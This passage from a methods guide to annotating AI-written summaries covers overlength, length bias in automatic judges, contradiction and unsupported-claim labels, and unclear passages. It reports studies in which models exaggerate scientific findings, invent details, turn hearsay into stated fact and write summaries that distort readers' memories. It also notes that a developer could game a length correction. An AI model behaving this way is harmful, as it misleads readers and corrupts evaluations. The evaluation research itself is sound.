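| BART | 25.0% | 78.5% |
| mT5 | 3.8% | 28.7% |

BART, a small model from before the chatbot era, was slightly more concise than GPT-4o but covered half as many key facts. Without a completeness score, a conciseness score would make a model that leaves out most of the source look better than it is.

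Agreement on matching key facts to sentences rose to 0.79, but that may overstate the improvement, because Min and colleagues showed annotators one answer from a language model, with a short reason, before they gave their own. The UniSumEval version of the task had offered no suggestion. When Min and colleagues rechecked a different UniSumEval task, in which annotators judged whether sentences were true to the source, they found that 95% of the annotators' mistakes matched the model's suggestion. They concluded that a single suggestion inflates agreement and harms accuracy.

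All these models are now old, so the tables don't rank current ones. The method still works on newer models, but it takes a lot of labour. The key-fact judgments in UniSumEval alone covered 101,013 pairs. Automatic scoring was least reliable for conciseness. The best-adapted automatic judge's correlation with human scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 for completeness, depending on the domain, but only from 0.02 to 0.49 for conciseness.

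### Measuring against the shortest sufficient answer

A different approach is to write the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, then measure how much longer the model's answer is. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* for YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a brief reply. The set has 60 vague or meaningless inputs, such as "help" or a row of emoji; 126 questions with a single factual answer; and 118 requests for one line of code. For the vague inputs, the shortest answer is usually a request for clarification.

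The excess is the number of characters beyond that answer, or zero if the reply is no longer than it. If the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius, the shortest sufficient answer is "0". A 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit value and a remark about air pressure has an excess of 146. Borisov and colleagues took the median excess in each group of prompts, then averaged the three medians. Here are some of the 76 models:

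| Model | Vague inputs | Factual questions | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

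GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the 76 models, had the least excess. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation between release date and excess was weak (0.21). The separate columns are more informative than the average. GPT-5, for example, was nearly as brief as possible on factual questions but wrote hundreds of surplus characters when the input was vague. When asked for the Git command that shows the state of a project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "git status" along with a heading, sample output and a list of variations.

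The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct, and it covers only tasks for which brevity is clearly right. A summary or report has no single shortest sufficient version, but an expert's answer can serve as a rough substitute. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the experts' reference answers to legal questions averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320, and only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the experts. The extra text was mostly headings, point-by-point discussion of undisputed matters, and unrequested background. Annotators who look only for errors would not mark this material, because it is true but unimportant.

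Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate in that test, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words per answer, so the better models probably wrote more for other reasons.

### How length distorts other measures

Excess length also affects measures unrelated to style, such as factual accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at five requested lengths. They split each text into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and then Google. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

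Although the drop is only four points, the 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many unsupported facts as the 100-word one if the number of facts grows in proportion to length. Raw error counts from texts of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and comparing error rates still favours the shorter text.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **One error leads to more.** They put a wrong fact into the first sentence and let the model continue. The facts after that sentence were as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%).
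- **A long text strains the model.** They had the model write a 200-word passage on a person's career after a passage on another topic, which ranged from about 100 to about 400 words. Accuracy in the career passage stayed near 92.5%.
- **The model runs out of things it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Spreading the words over two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

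The last explanation fits best. The study relied mainly on one model writing from memory, but a summary may face a similar limit because its source contains a limited number of facts. A 200-word summary of the four-sentence classifier note would have to repeat points, include filler, or add something the note doesn't contain.

Earlier evidence showed that people tend to choose the longer of two answers, though *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest effect. Model annotators also tend to favour longer text, and in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) they chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided.

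*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to control for length in comparisons of this kind. In AlpacaEval, a model annotator compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the average probability that the model's answer is better. Dubois and colleagues showed that length can easily change the win rate. With GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the same model scores 50% by definition, but it scored 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

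Their correction fits a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of three terms. One term stands for the general quality of the two models, one for how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and one for length:

length term = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The coefficient φ measures how much length sways the judge for that pair of models. Because tanh levels off, each additional word matters less than the one before. To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities again. If two models are equally good on every instruction and the length term is 0.6 in favour of the wordier one, the regression predicts that the wordier model wins 65% of the time, and the corrected rate is 50%.

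With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The model ranking's correlation with the ranking from human votes on the Chatbot Arena website also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues call those votes a silver standard, because voters too may reward superficial features. They also penalised large values of φ, because otherwise a developer could cut off the answers to instructions on which a model did badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to the answers' shortness.

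An answer with more key facts is usually longer, so length is not always the pure distraction that the correction assumes. A regression on word counts can't separate useful words from useless ones. Length and quality were also hard to separate in the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), where the output designed to be better was the longer one 99.3% of the time. The researchers then had annotators compare the best outputs with newly written, longer versions of weaker ones. They concede that even this does not isolate length, since the longer versions may contain more useful analysis.

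### Readers who want more

Some readers want detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to stop reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, from favouring length. Both lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Borisov and colleagues plan to add control tasks that call for detail, such as teaching or step-by-step instructions, so that their benchmark doesn't reward answers that are too short.

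The key-fact method has a similar problem, because the choice of key facts depends on the reader. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the same medical paper could call for a summary of treatments or of how a disease spreads. In the classifier note, a hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier may care only about the two accuracies and the missing third test. If those are the three key facts, only the second sentence of the invented summary conveys any of them, and conciseness falls from 60% to 20%. A researcher who wants to repeat the study, however, would object if the summary left out the 12,000 scans.

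Annotation guidelines should describe the reader and the purpose before listing key facts, and every model in a comparison should receive the same description in its prompt. Otherwise the evaluation penalises models for not meeting the needs of a reader their prompts didn't describe. If the evaluator can't describe the reader, annotators can still mark overruns, repetition and filler, but they have no fair basis for marking true material as unimportant.

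## Marking contradictions of the source

A contradiction cannot be true if the source is true, as with the invented summary's claim of 91% at both hospitals. Other faults look similar, and annotators have to tell them apart. Each of these sentences, also invented, could appear in a summary of the same note:

| Sentence in a summary | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Accuracy at hospital B was 91%." | Contradiction | The note gives 78%. |
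| "The team plans to test a third hospital." | Unsupported statement | The note mentions no plans, so the team may or may not have any. |
| "Classifiers often lose accuracy on scans from unfamiliar machines." | True addition | This is not in the note, but other research confirms it. |
| "Accuracy at hospital B was 78%. The classifier did equally well at both hospitals, reaching 91%." | Self-contradiction | The two sentences cannot both be true, whatever the source contains. |

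A true addition is a correct statement that the source doesn't support, and an annotator can identify it only by looking outside the source. An annotator can see a self-contradiction without the source, but needs the source to find out which statement is wrong. Here the 78% is right, so the mark belongs on the second sentence.

It is easier to show that a statement contradicts the source than that it is unsupported. An annotator can establish a contradiction with a single passage, which usually also supplies the correction. To establish that a statement is unsupported, the annotator has to read the whole source and find no support for it. Someone then has to verify the statement elsewhere or delete it.

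### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Many studies of summaries use an older pair of terms. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* defines intrinsic errors as those that misrepresent the source's content, and extrinsic errors as those that introduce terms or concepts the source doesn't contain. It is tempting to read "intrinsic" as contradiction and "extrinsic" as unsupported. But the older pair describes where the wrong material came from, while the newer one describes whether the claim is compatible with the source. All four combinations are possible:

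| | Contradiction | Unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | "Accuracy was 78% at hospital A." | "Most of the scans came from hospital A." |
| Extrinsic | "Accuracy at hospital B was 85%." | "All the patients were over 60." |

The 85% figure also shows why annotators disagree about the older labels, intrinsic and extrinsic, because it both misrepresents a result in the source and introduces a number that is not there. The study had a "mixed" label for errors that one annotator called intrinsic and another extrinsic, and some of these errors both misrepresented the source and added to it.

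The older pair is useful for finding out why a model makes errors. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, both long obsolete, summarise 50 articles each from news, medical research and US legislation. Two linguists marked the errors in the news summaries, two doctors those in medicine and two lawyers those in legislation. The news summaries had the largest share of sentences with errors, which surprised the researchers because developers most often test summarisers on news. They also had more extrinsic errors, whereas most errors in law and medicine looked like misreadings of the source.

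One possible explanation, which the researchers present as a hypothesis, is that the models knew more about the news and filled in details from memory. When given only an article's title and asked for an overview, the models reproduced more of the original text for news than for the other two fields. Copying is a rival explanation, because the models copied most from the medical papers, and a copied sentence is unlikely to contradict its source. Summaries that shared more three-word sequences with their source tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.61 for news, 0.38 for legislation and 0.16 for medicine. An evaluator who finds few contradictions should therefore check how much of the text the model copied.

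Besides true and false additions, the study had a category for statements that used to be true, such as one that names a former president as the current one. Such statements deserve their own label when a model writes from memory about things that change.

### Finer subtypes

Some evaluators also want to know what kind of detail is wrong. The list below covers the most common kinds, again illustrated with invented sentences about the classifier note.

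| Subtype | Altered sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | "Accuracy was 78% at hospital A." | Contradiction |
| Number | "The team trained the classifier on 1,200 scans." | Contradiction |
| Relation | "The classifier did better at hospital B than at hospital A." | Contradiction |
| Time | "The team had tested a third hospital before writing the note." | Contradiction |
| Attribution | "According to staff at hospital B, different scanners may explain the drop." | Unsupported statement |
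| Certainty | "Different scanners caused the drop." | Unsupported statement |

The sentences about attribution and certainty are unsupported because they could still be true. Staff at hospital B may well have said this, and the scanners may well be the cause. Annotators should record both the subtype and the label, because they are separate pieces of information.

Recent models still make most of these errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested five models from early 2026 by asking each to write an abstract from the paper's own unpublished text. It found eight errors, at least one per model. Gemini changed the name of a fact-checking method from FaStFact to FactCheck (entity). Claude counted eight linguistic measures where the paper has seven (number). Gemini also reversed a finding about bias in models that judge their own work, reporting that it affected scores for informativeness when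 it had affected those for coherence and conciseness (relation). These three errors are contradictions. Qwen made an unsupported claim that the advantage of human-written summaries was greatest on one particular test, with a range of 0.08 to 0.13. The paper gives only a range of 0.04 to 0.13 across four tests. One paper is too few to estimate error rates, but the examples show that these mistakes are now small and plausible enough for a reader who knows the topic to miss.

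Errors of certainty, time and attribution can occur together. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested mem0, a program that stores notes for AI agents, on 15 short statements, ten of them hearsay. Given a rumour that Alice had admin access after a reorganisation, mem0 stored it as fact, added that Alice had been promoted, and dated the promotion to late July or early August 2026. In another case, it replaced "reportedly" with "user reports", which attributes the claim to a particular person. These notes were for software, but a summariser that rewrites hearsay in this way would mislead human readers too.

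### The annotator's procedure

The checklist for choosing a category covers whether a claim can be true if the source is true, and whether the source supports it. When a sentence contains several facts, annotators need to break these questions into steps.

1. **Split the sentence into claims.** Each claim should make sense alone, so the annotator replaces pronouns with names. "It reached 91% at both hospitals" becomes "The classifier reached 91% at hospital A" and "The classifier reached 91% at hospital B".
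2. **Find the passage.** The annotator looks for the part of the source that bears on each claim and links the two. Here both claims depend on the note's second sentence.
3. **Ask whether both can be true.** The annotator assumes that the passage is correct and asks whether the claim could still be true. The claim about hospital A could be, but the claim about hospital B could not.
4. **Label the claim.** If the claim and the passage cannot both be true, the claim is a contradiction. If they can, the annotator checks whether the source states or readily implies the claim. If so, it is correct, and otherwise it is unsupported.

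If a summary gives a figure for "both hospitals" that is correct only for hospital A, the annotator marks "both hospitals" as a single contradiction, because one correction fixes it. Marking the whole sentence would also label the accurate figure for hospital A as an error.

The fourth step needs a rule about inference. Annotators for *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* had to mark information that was not explicit in the source and that they could not readily infer from it. By that standard, "accuracy was 13 points lower at hospital B" is correct, since it takes only a subtraction. "The classifier is not ready for use" should be marked, because the note doesn't specify what accuracy a hospital needs.

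The second step can also go wrong when an annotator stops at the first relevant passage. Suppose a summary claimed that the team had tested the classifier at every hospital in its network, including a third one. The first two sentences of the note seem relevant and don't contradict this claim, but the last one does. For claims with words such as "all", "only" or "never", the annotator has to read to the end of the source.

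Marking contradictions of the source is slow. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two medical students in their final years of training marked 200 short summaries against hospital records of at most 4,000 characters. After practising on twelve examples, they worked independently and settled their differences by discussion. Each spent 70 hours on the task, or about 21 minutes per summary. Annotators given three minutes for a text of that length are likely to miss errors.

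### Hard cases

Annotators usually agree about wrong names but have more difficulty with loose wording, which is also a common source of contradictions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined news summaries from three web browsers with built-in AI. Most of the summaries were mostly accurate, but only 42.1% of those from Comet, 25.3% from Edge and 12.1% from Chrome were fully accurate. The paper then analysed 880 sentences to identify the errors. Inaccurate wording accounted for 31.6% of the facts that contradicted the article, but only 14.6% of those that could not be verified from it.

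Rounding is the simplest case. If the source gives 78% for hospital B, "about 80%" is compatible with it, and few readers would object to "80%" without the "about", though strictly it is incompatible. A reasonable rule is to accept any figure that is correct at the precision given. But rounding two figures can distort the difference between them. "About 90% at one hospital and about 80% at the other" reduces a gap of 13 points to 10, so annotators should check comparisons as well as single numbers. Some tasks rule out rounding. For instance, the prompt for the abstracts in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* included an instruction not to reword quantities in a way that changed their precision.

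Missing qualifiers are harder to label. According to the note, the drop "may come from different scanners". If a summary claims that the drop comes from different scanners, the claim is unsupported, because it could be true. If the summary claims that the team found this to be the cause, it is a contradiction, because the team offered it only as a possibility. Since these errors are almost the same but get different labels, recording both under the subtype "certainty" lets the evaluator count them together later.

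A summary can also make a claim wider than the study behind it. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes an analysis of 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models, since replaced by newer ones. Six of the ten systematically exaggerated the original claims. Often the model changed only the tense and scope, turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". Asking the models for more accuracy made the problem worse, which suggests that evaluators can't rely on a stricter prompt to remove it.

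An annotator who checks only names and numbers will pass such a sentence, because everything in it has a counterpart in the source. The specialists who marked news, legal and medical summaries met the same problem, and used the "other" comment box for summaries that contained no clear misunderstanding but gave a misleading impression by generalising from something specific. It helps to write out the implied scope of each claim before comparing it with the source. "The classifier is 91% accurate" becomes "The classifier is 91% accurate at any hospital", which the result from hospital B contradicts. If the note had reported only on hospital A, the same sentence would be unsupported rather than contradicted.

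Relative dates can produce false alarms. *FACTWASH* ran an automatic check for added information on 13 of mem0's stored notes, and the check flagged eight. In five of those eight, mem0 had only replaced a word such as "yesterday" with a calendar date. This inference is sound if the source's date is known, so annotators need that date along with the text.

A source sometimes contradicts itself. Suppose the classifier note gave 87% for hospital B in a table but 78% in the text. A summary with either figure would contradict one part of the source and agree with another. The fairest approach is to mark a contradiction only if the summary conflicts with every relevant passage, and to record the inconsistency as a problem in the source. If one passage clearly corrects another, as an erratum does, the summary should be checked against the correction. A summary that reports both figures and points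 out the discrepancy is accurate, but one that states them in different places without comment will look like it contradicts itself. This problem is far more common in research reports that draw on many documents than in summaries of a single text.

### Whether additions should count as errors

The definitions so far treat the source as the only evidence. Hegselmann and colleagues adopted this rule for patient summaries, the plain-language explanations that a hospital gives to people going home. They adapted their protocol from Thomson and Reiter's work on basketball reports, which let annotators look things up on the internet. The hospital study instead accepted only one section of the record, a short account of the patient's stay, as evidence about the patient, because annotators could not be expected to read everything the hospital held on each person.

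Nine of the protocol's eleven labels are subtypes of unsupported facts, which made up most of the errors. The other two are for contradicted and incorrect facts. The one exception to the rule about evidence is that general medical knowledge and advice, such as a reminder to take medicines as prescribed, is acceptable even if the record doesn't mention it. The label for incorrect facts is useful here because general advice can be wrong without contradicting the record.

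The rule leads to odd results when the writer is a doctor. The researchers marked 100 summaries written by doctors and found many "hallucinations", but point out that these usually shouldn't count as errors. A doctor may know something that nobody documented, that appears in another part of the record, or that changed just before the patient left.

These additions affect models trained on them. The researchers took the same 100 doctor-written summaries, removed or replaced everything the record didn't support, and compared models trained on the original and cleaned versions. Each row below averages 20 summaries, and "errors" covers unsupported, contradicted and incorrect facts.

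| Model | Examples it learned from | Errors | Missing key facts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Llama 2 made 40% fewer errors after learning from the cleaned examples, without leaving out more key facts. For GPT-4, the three averages correspond to 14, 8 and 9 errors in 20 summaries, which is too few to show much. Both models are long out of date. A human-written reference may contain accurate information that a model could only have invented, such as a follow-up appointment that the doctor arranged but the source doesn't mention.

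*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* extends this into a general objection to checking summaries only against the source. The paper argues that people add outside material on purpose, to give context, while models more often add it by fabrication. A source-only check treats both as errors and so penalises human writers more. The paper tests this with four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and score how many of them the evidence supports. Each method was run once with both the source and web pages as evidence, and once with the source alone.

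With web pages included, human summaries scored higher than those of the five models, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the source alone, the results depended on the material:

| Material | Did the prompt forbid additions? | Human summaries | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese literary texts | Yes | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| Research papers, for a general audience | No | 0.689 | 0.741 |
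| News from several articles | Yes | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Academic talks | Yes | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| EU legal texts | Yes | 0.850 | 0.787 |

The models scored higher than the human writers only on the research papers. Science writers who address a general audience routinely explain terms and add background that the paper leaves out, and the source-only check counted these additions against them. Once the researchers allowed evidence from the web, the human score for the research papers rose to about the level of the other four.

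The objection is weaker for the many tasks that forbid additions, as the prompts for four of the study's five sets of material did. If a lawyer asks for a summary of a regulation and nothing else, a correct remark about a different regulation is still a fault, because the lawyer may take it for part of the text. On those four sets, human summaries scored higher under the source-only check too, so the choice of evidence didn't change the ranking. The objection is strongest for tasks that invite explanation.

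These scores deserve some caution because GPT-5.4 did the splitting and checking in all four methods and was also one of the five models tested. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between four independent checks would be.

Checking a summary against the web can also miss a contradiction. Suppose the classifier team later improved its program and reported 91% accuracy at both hospitals. A checker that accepts support from anywhere would then approve the invented summary, although it still misreports the note. Outside evidence can be used to check whether an addition is true, but not whether a summary represents its source correctly.

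The same annotations can serve both sides of the dispute over whether true but unsupported claims are errors. Annotators first label every claim against the source alone, then look up only the unsupported ones and record whether each is true, false or impossible to verify. If the task forbids additions, the evaluator counts all unsupported claims as errors. If it invites explanation, the evaluator leaves out the true ones. Contradictions count as errors in both cases, unless the source is wrong and the task allows the writer to correct it.

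### How misleading summaries affect readers

People who know the source may not notice when a summary gets it wrong. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed participants an animation of a car accident involving a pedestrian and later gave them an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary of it. Participants then took a recognition test on what they had seen. According to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, in *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), the 331 participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours after the video. Those with an accurate summary remembered the key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those with a misleading one. Telling people that AI had produced the summary made no difference.

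An annotator who marks summaries from memory hours after reading the source may be subject to the same effect, so the source should stay on screen beside the text.

The researchers also asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of the accident video and a near-identical one. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries left out that the car hit the pedestrian. A count of contradictions would not include these omissions.

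The effect may be smaller for written material. PsyPost's *conversational ai can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an earlier experiment with articles. People who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those who did not, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who discussed the article with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the effect was large in only one.

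Most people who read a summary have not read the source, so they cannot recognize a false statement from memory. The harm to them depends on what they will do with the statement, and annotators should grade severity on that basis. If the invented summary had given 12,500 scans instead of 12,000, that would be a contradiction, but a minor one for almost any reader, unlike the false 91%.

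## Marking unclear passages

To mark a sentence as unclear, an annotator has to show what the intended reader still doesn't know after reading it. Although a passage in the source can prove a contradiction, it can't prove that a sentence is unclear.

### Writing down the reader's question

For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) hired four experienced proofreaders to read GPT-4's summaries of 100 newly published books. Whenever a passage confused them, the proofreaders highlighted it and wrote down the question it left open. One summary mentioned "a mysterious man" and never came back to him, so the proofreader asked who he was. They made 1,193 such marks and spent about half an hour on each summary.

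The proofreaders never saw the books, so they were in the same position as most people who read a summary. An annotator who has just read the classifier note knows about the scanners and may fill the gap in "various factors" without noticing. It is therefore best to mark unclear passages before opening the source, then open it to write the repairs and look for contradictions.

Long texts also need a rule about where a reader may look for an explanation. *SNaC* (2022), an earlier scheme for summaries of books and films, had annotators read two to four sentences at a time and judge each segment against everything before it. Under this rule, a term that a report uses on page 2 but doesn't define until page 9 is unclear on page 2.

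Chang and colleagues sorted the questions into eight types. GPT-4 could not process a whole book at once, so it either revised one running summary after each chunk, or summarised every chunk and merged the summaries. The figures are errors per 100 sentences.

| Type | What confused the reader | Running summary | Merged summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place without enough context | 7.3 | 3.7 |
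| Event omission | An event without its key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | A sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | The same information twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | A detail that doesn't matter to the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | A contradiction within the story | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | Faulty grammar or ambiguous wording | 0.8 | 0.7 |

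The rates are outdated, since GPT-4 is an old model. But well over half of the errors were omissions, and very few were errors of language. The proofreaders were mostly confused by things that the summary mentioned but didn't explain, which can happen in fluent prose.

Some of these types belong elsewhere in a taxonomy like the one used here. Duplication and salience are forms of overlength, and inconsistency is self-contradiction. What Chang and colleagues call an omission is usually unclarity. An error is unclarity if the text itself makes a reader ask the question, and a true omission if only someone who knows the source would miss the information, as with the untested third hospital.

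### Five kinds of unclarity

Annotators find unclarity more easily if they know what forms it takes. The sentences in this table are again invented and could appear in summaries of the classifier note.

| Kind | Test question | Unclear | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague claim | Can the reader say which thing, how much and in which direction? | "Accuracy varied considerably." | "Accuracy was 91% at hospital A and 78% at hospital B." |
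| Undefined term or reference | Can the reader say what every name, abbreviation and pronoun stands for? | "HB accuracy was 78%." | "Accuracy at hospital B was 78%." |
| Two readings | Can the annotator write two paraphrases, one of which could be true and the other false? | "Accuracy was 13% lower at hospital B." | "Accuracy was 13 percentage points lower at hospital B." |
| Missing link | Can the reader say what this sentence has to do with the one before? | "Accuracy was 78% at hospital B. The scanners were different." | "Accuracy was 78% at hospital B, perhaps because the scanners were different." |
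| Fits any source | Would the sentence be just as true in a summary of another study on the subject? | "The results highlight the importance of testing in diverse settings." | "The classifier did worse at the second hospital, and the team has not tested a third." |

The sentence with two readings could mean that accuracy fell from 91% to 78%, or that it fell by 13% of 91, to about 79%. Only 78% matches the note, but the annotator still marks unclarity rather than contradiction because the writer may have meant the right figure. If almost every intended reader would choose the false reading, however, contradiction is the better label.

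Sentences that fit any source are easy to confuse with filler. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often wrote vague sentences, such as a remark that a novel "highlights the resilience and determination of the characters", which is true of many novels. The annotator can look in the source for a specific claim that the vague sentence stands in for. If there is one and the text hasn't already stated it, the sentence is unclear and the repair is to state that claim. Otherwise, the sentence is filler and the repair is to delete it.

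### Repairing "various factors"

With the note closed, the annotator marks "Various factors may affect performance" as a vague claim and writes down the questions it leaves open: which factors affect performance, and do they improve or worsen it? The word "may" does not make the claim vague.

The annotator then opens the note to see what it allows. The team names one possible cause (different scanners), one direction (a drop) and one place (hospital B), and offers the cause only as a possibility. So the word "various" has no support. The note does allow this:

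> Different scanners may explain the lower accuracy at hospital B.

The next sentence of the summary, "The drop may come from different scanners", partly answers the annotator's questions. A generous reader will take the scanners to be one of the factors, but will still wonder what the others are, and the note has no others. One repaired sentence can replace both:

> We trained a classifier on 12,000 scans. It reached 91% at hospital A and 78% at hospital B. Different scanners may explain the gap.

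This version has 24 words, one under the limit, though it still leaves out the untested third hospital.

### Stating the reader

Whether a passage is clear depends on who reads it. Someone who works at hospital B understands "HB accuracy", but other readers may not. Without a description of the reader, annotators judge clarity by their own knowledge, as SCARECROW's crowdworkers did when they marked technical jargon.

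For *PERCS*, Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 500 biomedical abstracts for four kinds of reader, with a separate prompt for each kind. One abstract was about C-reactive protein, which doctors measure to detect infection.

| Reader | Instructions in the prompt | How the summary presents the protein | Average length of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Write as if for tenth-grade pupils and avoid jargon | A protein that doctors use to check for infection | 271 words |
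| Pre-medical student | Explain any essential technical term briefly | A substance that the liver makes in response to inflammation | 243 words |
| Researcher in another field | Use accessible language and explain necessary terms | A marker for detecting infections | 246 words |
| Medical expert | Do not simplify technical terms | By its name, with exact levels | 166 words |

Two practising physicians then checked and corrected all 2,000 summaries. They classified errors into eleven types in four groups: faulty new information such as a wrong definition, faulty inferences from the abstract, problems of structure and readability, and fabricated content. Unclarity falls mainly in the structure and readability group. "Structure error" covers disorganised text, such as results placed under background. "Persona relevance" covers language too technical or too simple for the reader, so an unexplained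 term can be an error in the lay summary but correct in the expert one.

After practising on 32 summaries, the physicians agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 over 420 sentences. That figure combines all the error types, so they may have agreed less about whether the language suited the reader.

Other raters scored the corrected summaries from 1 to 5, and the expert versions averaged 1.59 for plain language but 4.57 for usefulness to their intended reader. Difficult wording is not a fault when the intended reader can understand it, so annotators should not mark it.

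The lay summaries were over 100 words longer than the expert ones, partly because they included definitions. If an evaluator sets the same tight word limit for both audiences, a model may have to exceed it or leave terms unexplained.

"Layperson" is a loose description of a reader. Chan, Han and colleagues (*ReLay*, 2026) surveyed people without medical training and found that 83% were familiar with depression as a health topic but only 6% with nephritis, an inflammation of the kidneys. A useful description therefore lists what the reader knows. For the classifier note, the reader might be a hospital manager who understands percentages and knows what a scanner is, but has never worked with machine learning.

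Recruiting the readers themselves is better still, because an expert annotator would have to guess which sentences and words those readers find difficult. For *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), researchers asked people from scientific and technical fields outside computer science to select the sentences they found hard to understand and highlight the words they found complex.

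### Caution and disliked style

Careful writing can look vague. "Different scanners may explain the gap" is less definite than "different scanners caused the gap", but a reader can tell that the writer is claiming only a possibility. A hedge is justified if the source hedges the same claim to about the same degree. If the source doesn't, the hedge is an error of certainty. "The classifier seemed to reach 91%" is easy to understand, but it casts doubt on a figure that the team reported without hedging.

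Style is harder to separate from clarity, because annotators often call a sentence unclear when they dislike it. Asking whether the sentence leaves the reader with a question helps here too. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates unnatural language with the sentence "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry." This is clumsy but clear, because it leaves no question open.

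*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) has the most detailed list of what professional writers object to in model prose, but the list mixes unclear writing with faults of style. Eight trained creative writers each edited 25 machine-written paragraphs and labelled every edit in their own words. They used 50 different labels, such as "fluff", "hackneyed" and "show don't tell". Two of the researchers merged these into seven categories, keeping only those that included labels from at least four writers.

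Eighteen writers, three of them from the original group, then used the categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Their 8,035 edits form a collection called LAMP. The writers chose "other" only ten times.

| Category | Typical fault | Does it concern clarity? |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Misused words, unclear pronouns | Sometimes, as with a pronoun that could refer to two things |
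| Poor sentence structure | Missing transitions, run-on sentences | Often |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Repetition, stating what is already implied | No, this is overlength |
| Cliché | Overused phrases and images | No |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Broad generalisations | Yes |
| Purple prose | Ornate wording that conveys little | Only if it hides the meaning |
| Tense inconsistency | Unmotivated shifts between past and present | Only if the order of events becomes uncertain |

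Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, redundant exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%. An evaluator who reported all seven categories as unclarity would be counting many style problems as unclear passages.

About three quarters of the paragraphs were literary fiction and the rest were creative non-fiction such as travel and food writing, so the percentages are weak evidence about summaries. Summaries also need different repairs. In one example, a writer replaced a general opening about a pain specialist with a list of the complaints the doctor treated. A novelist can invent such details, but someone repairing a summary has to find them in the source.

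### How far annotators agree

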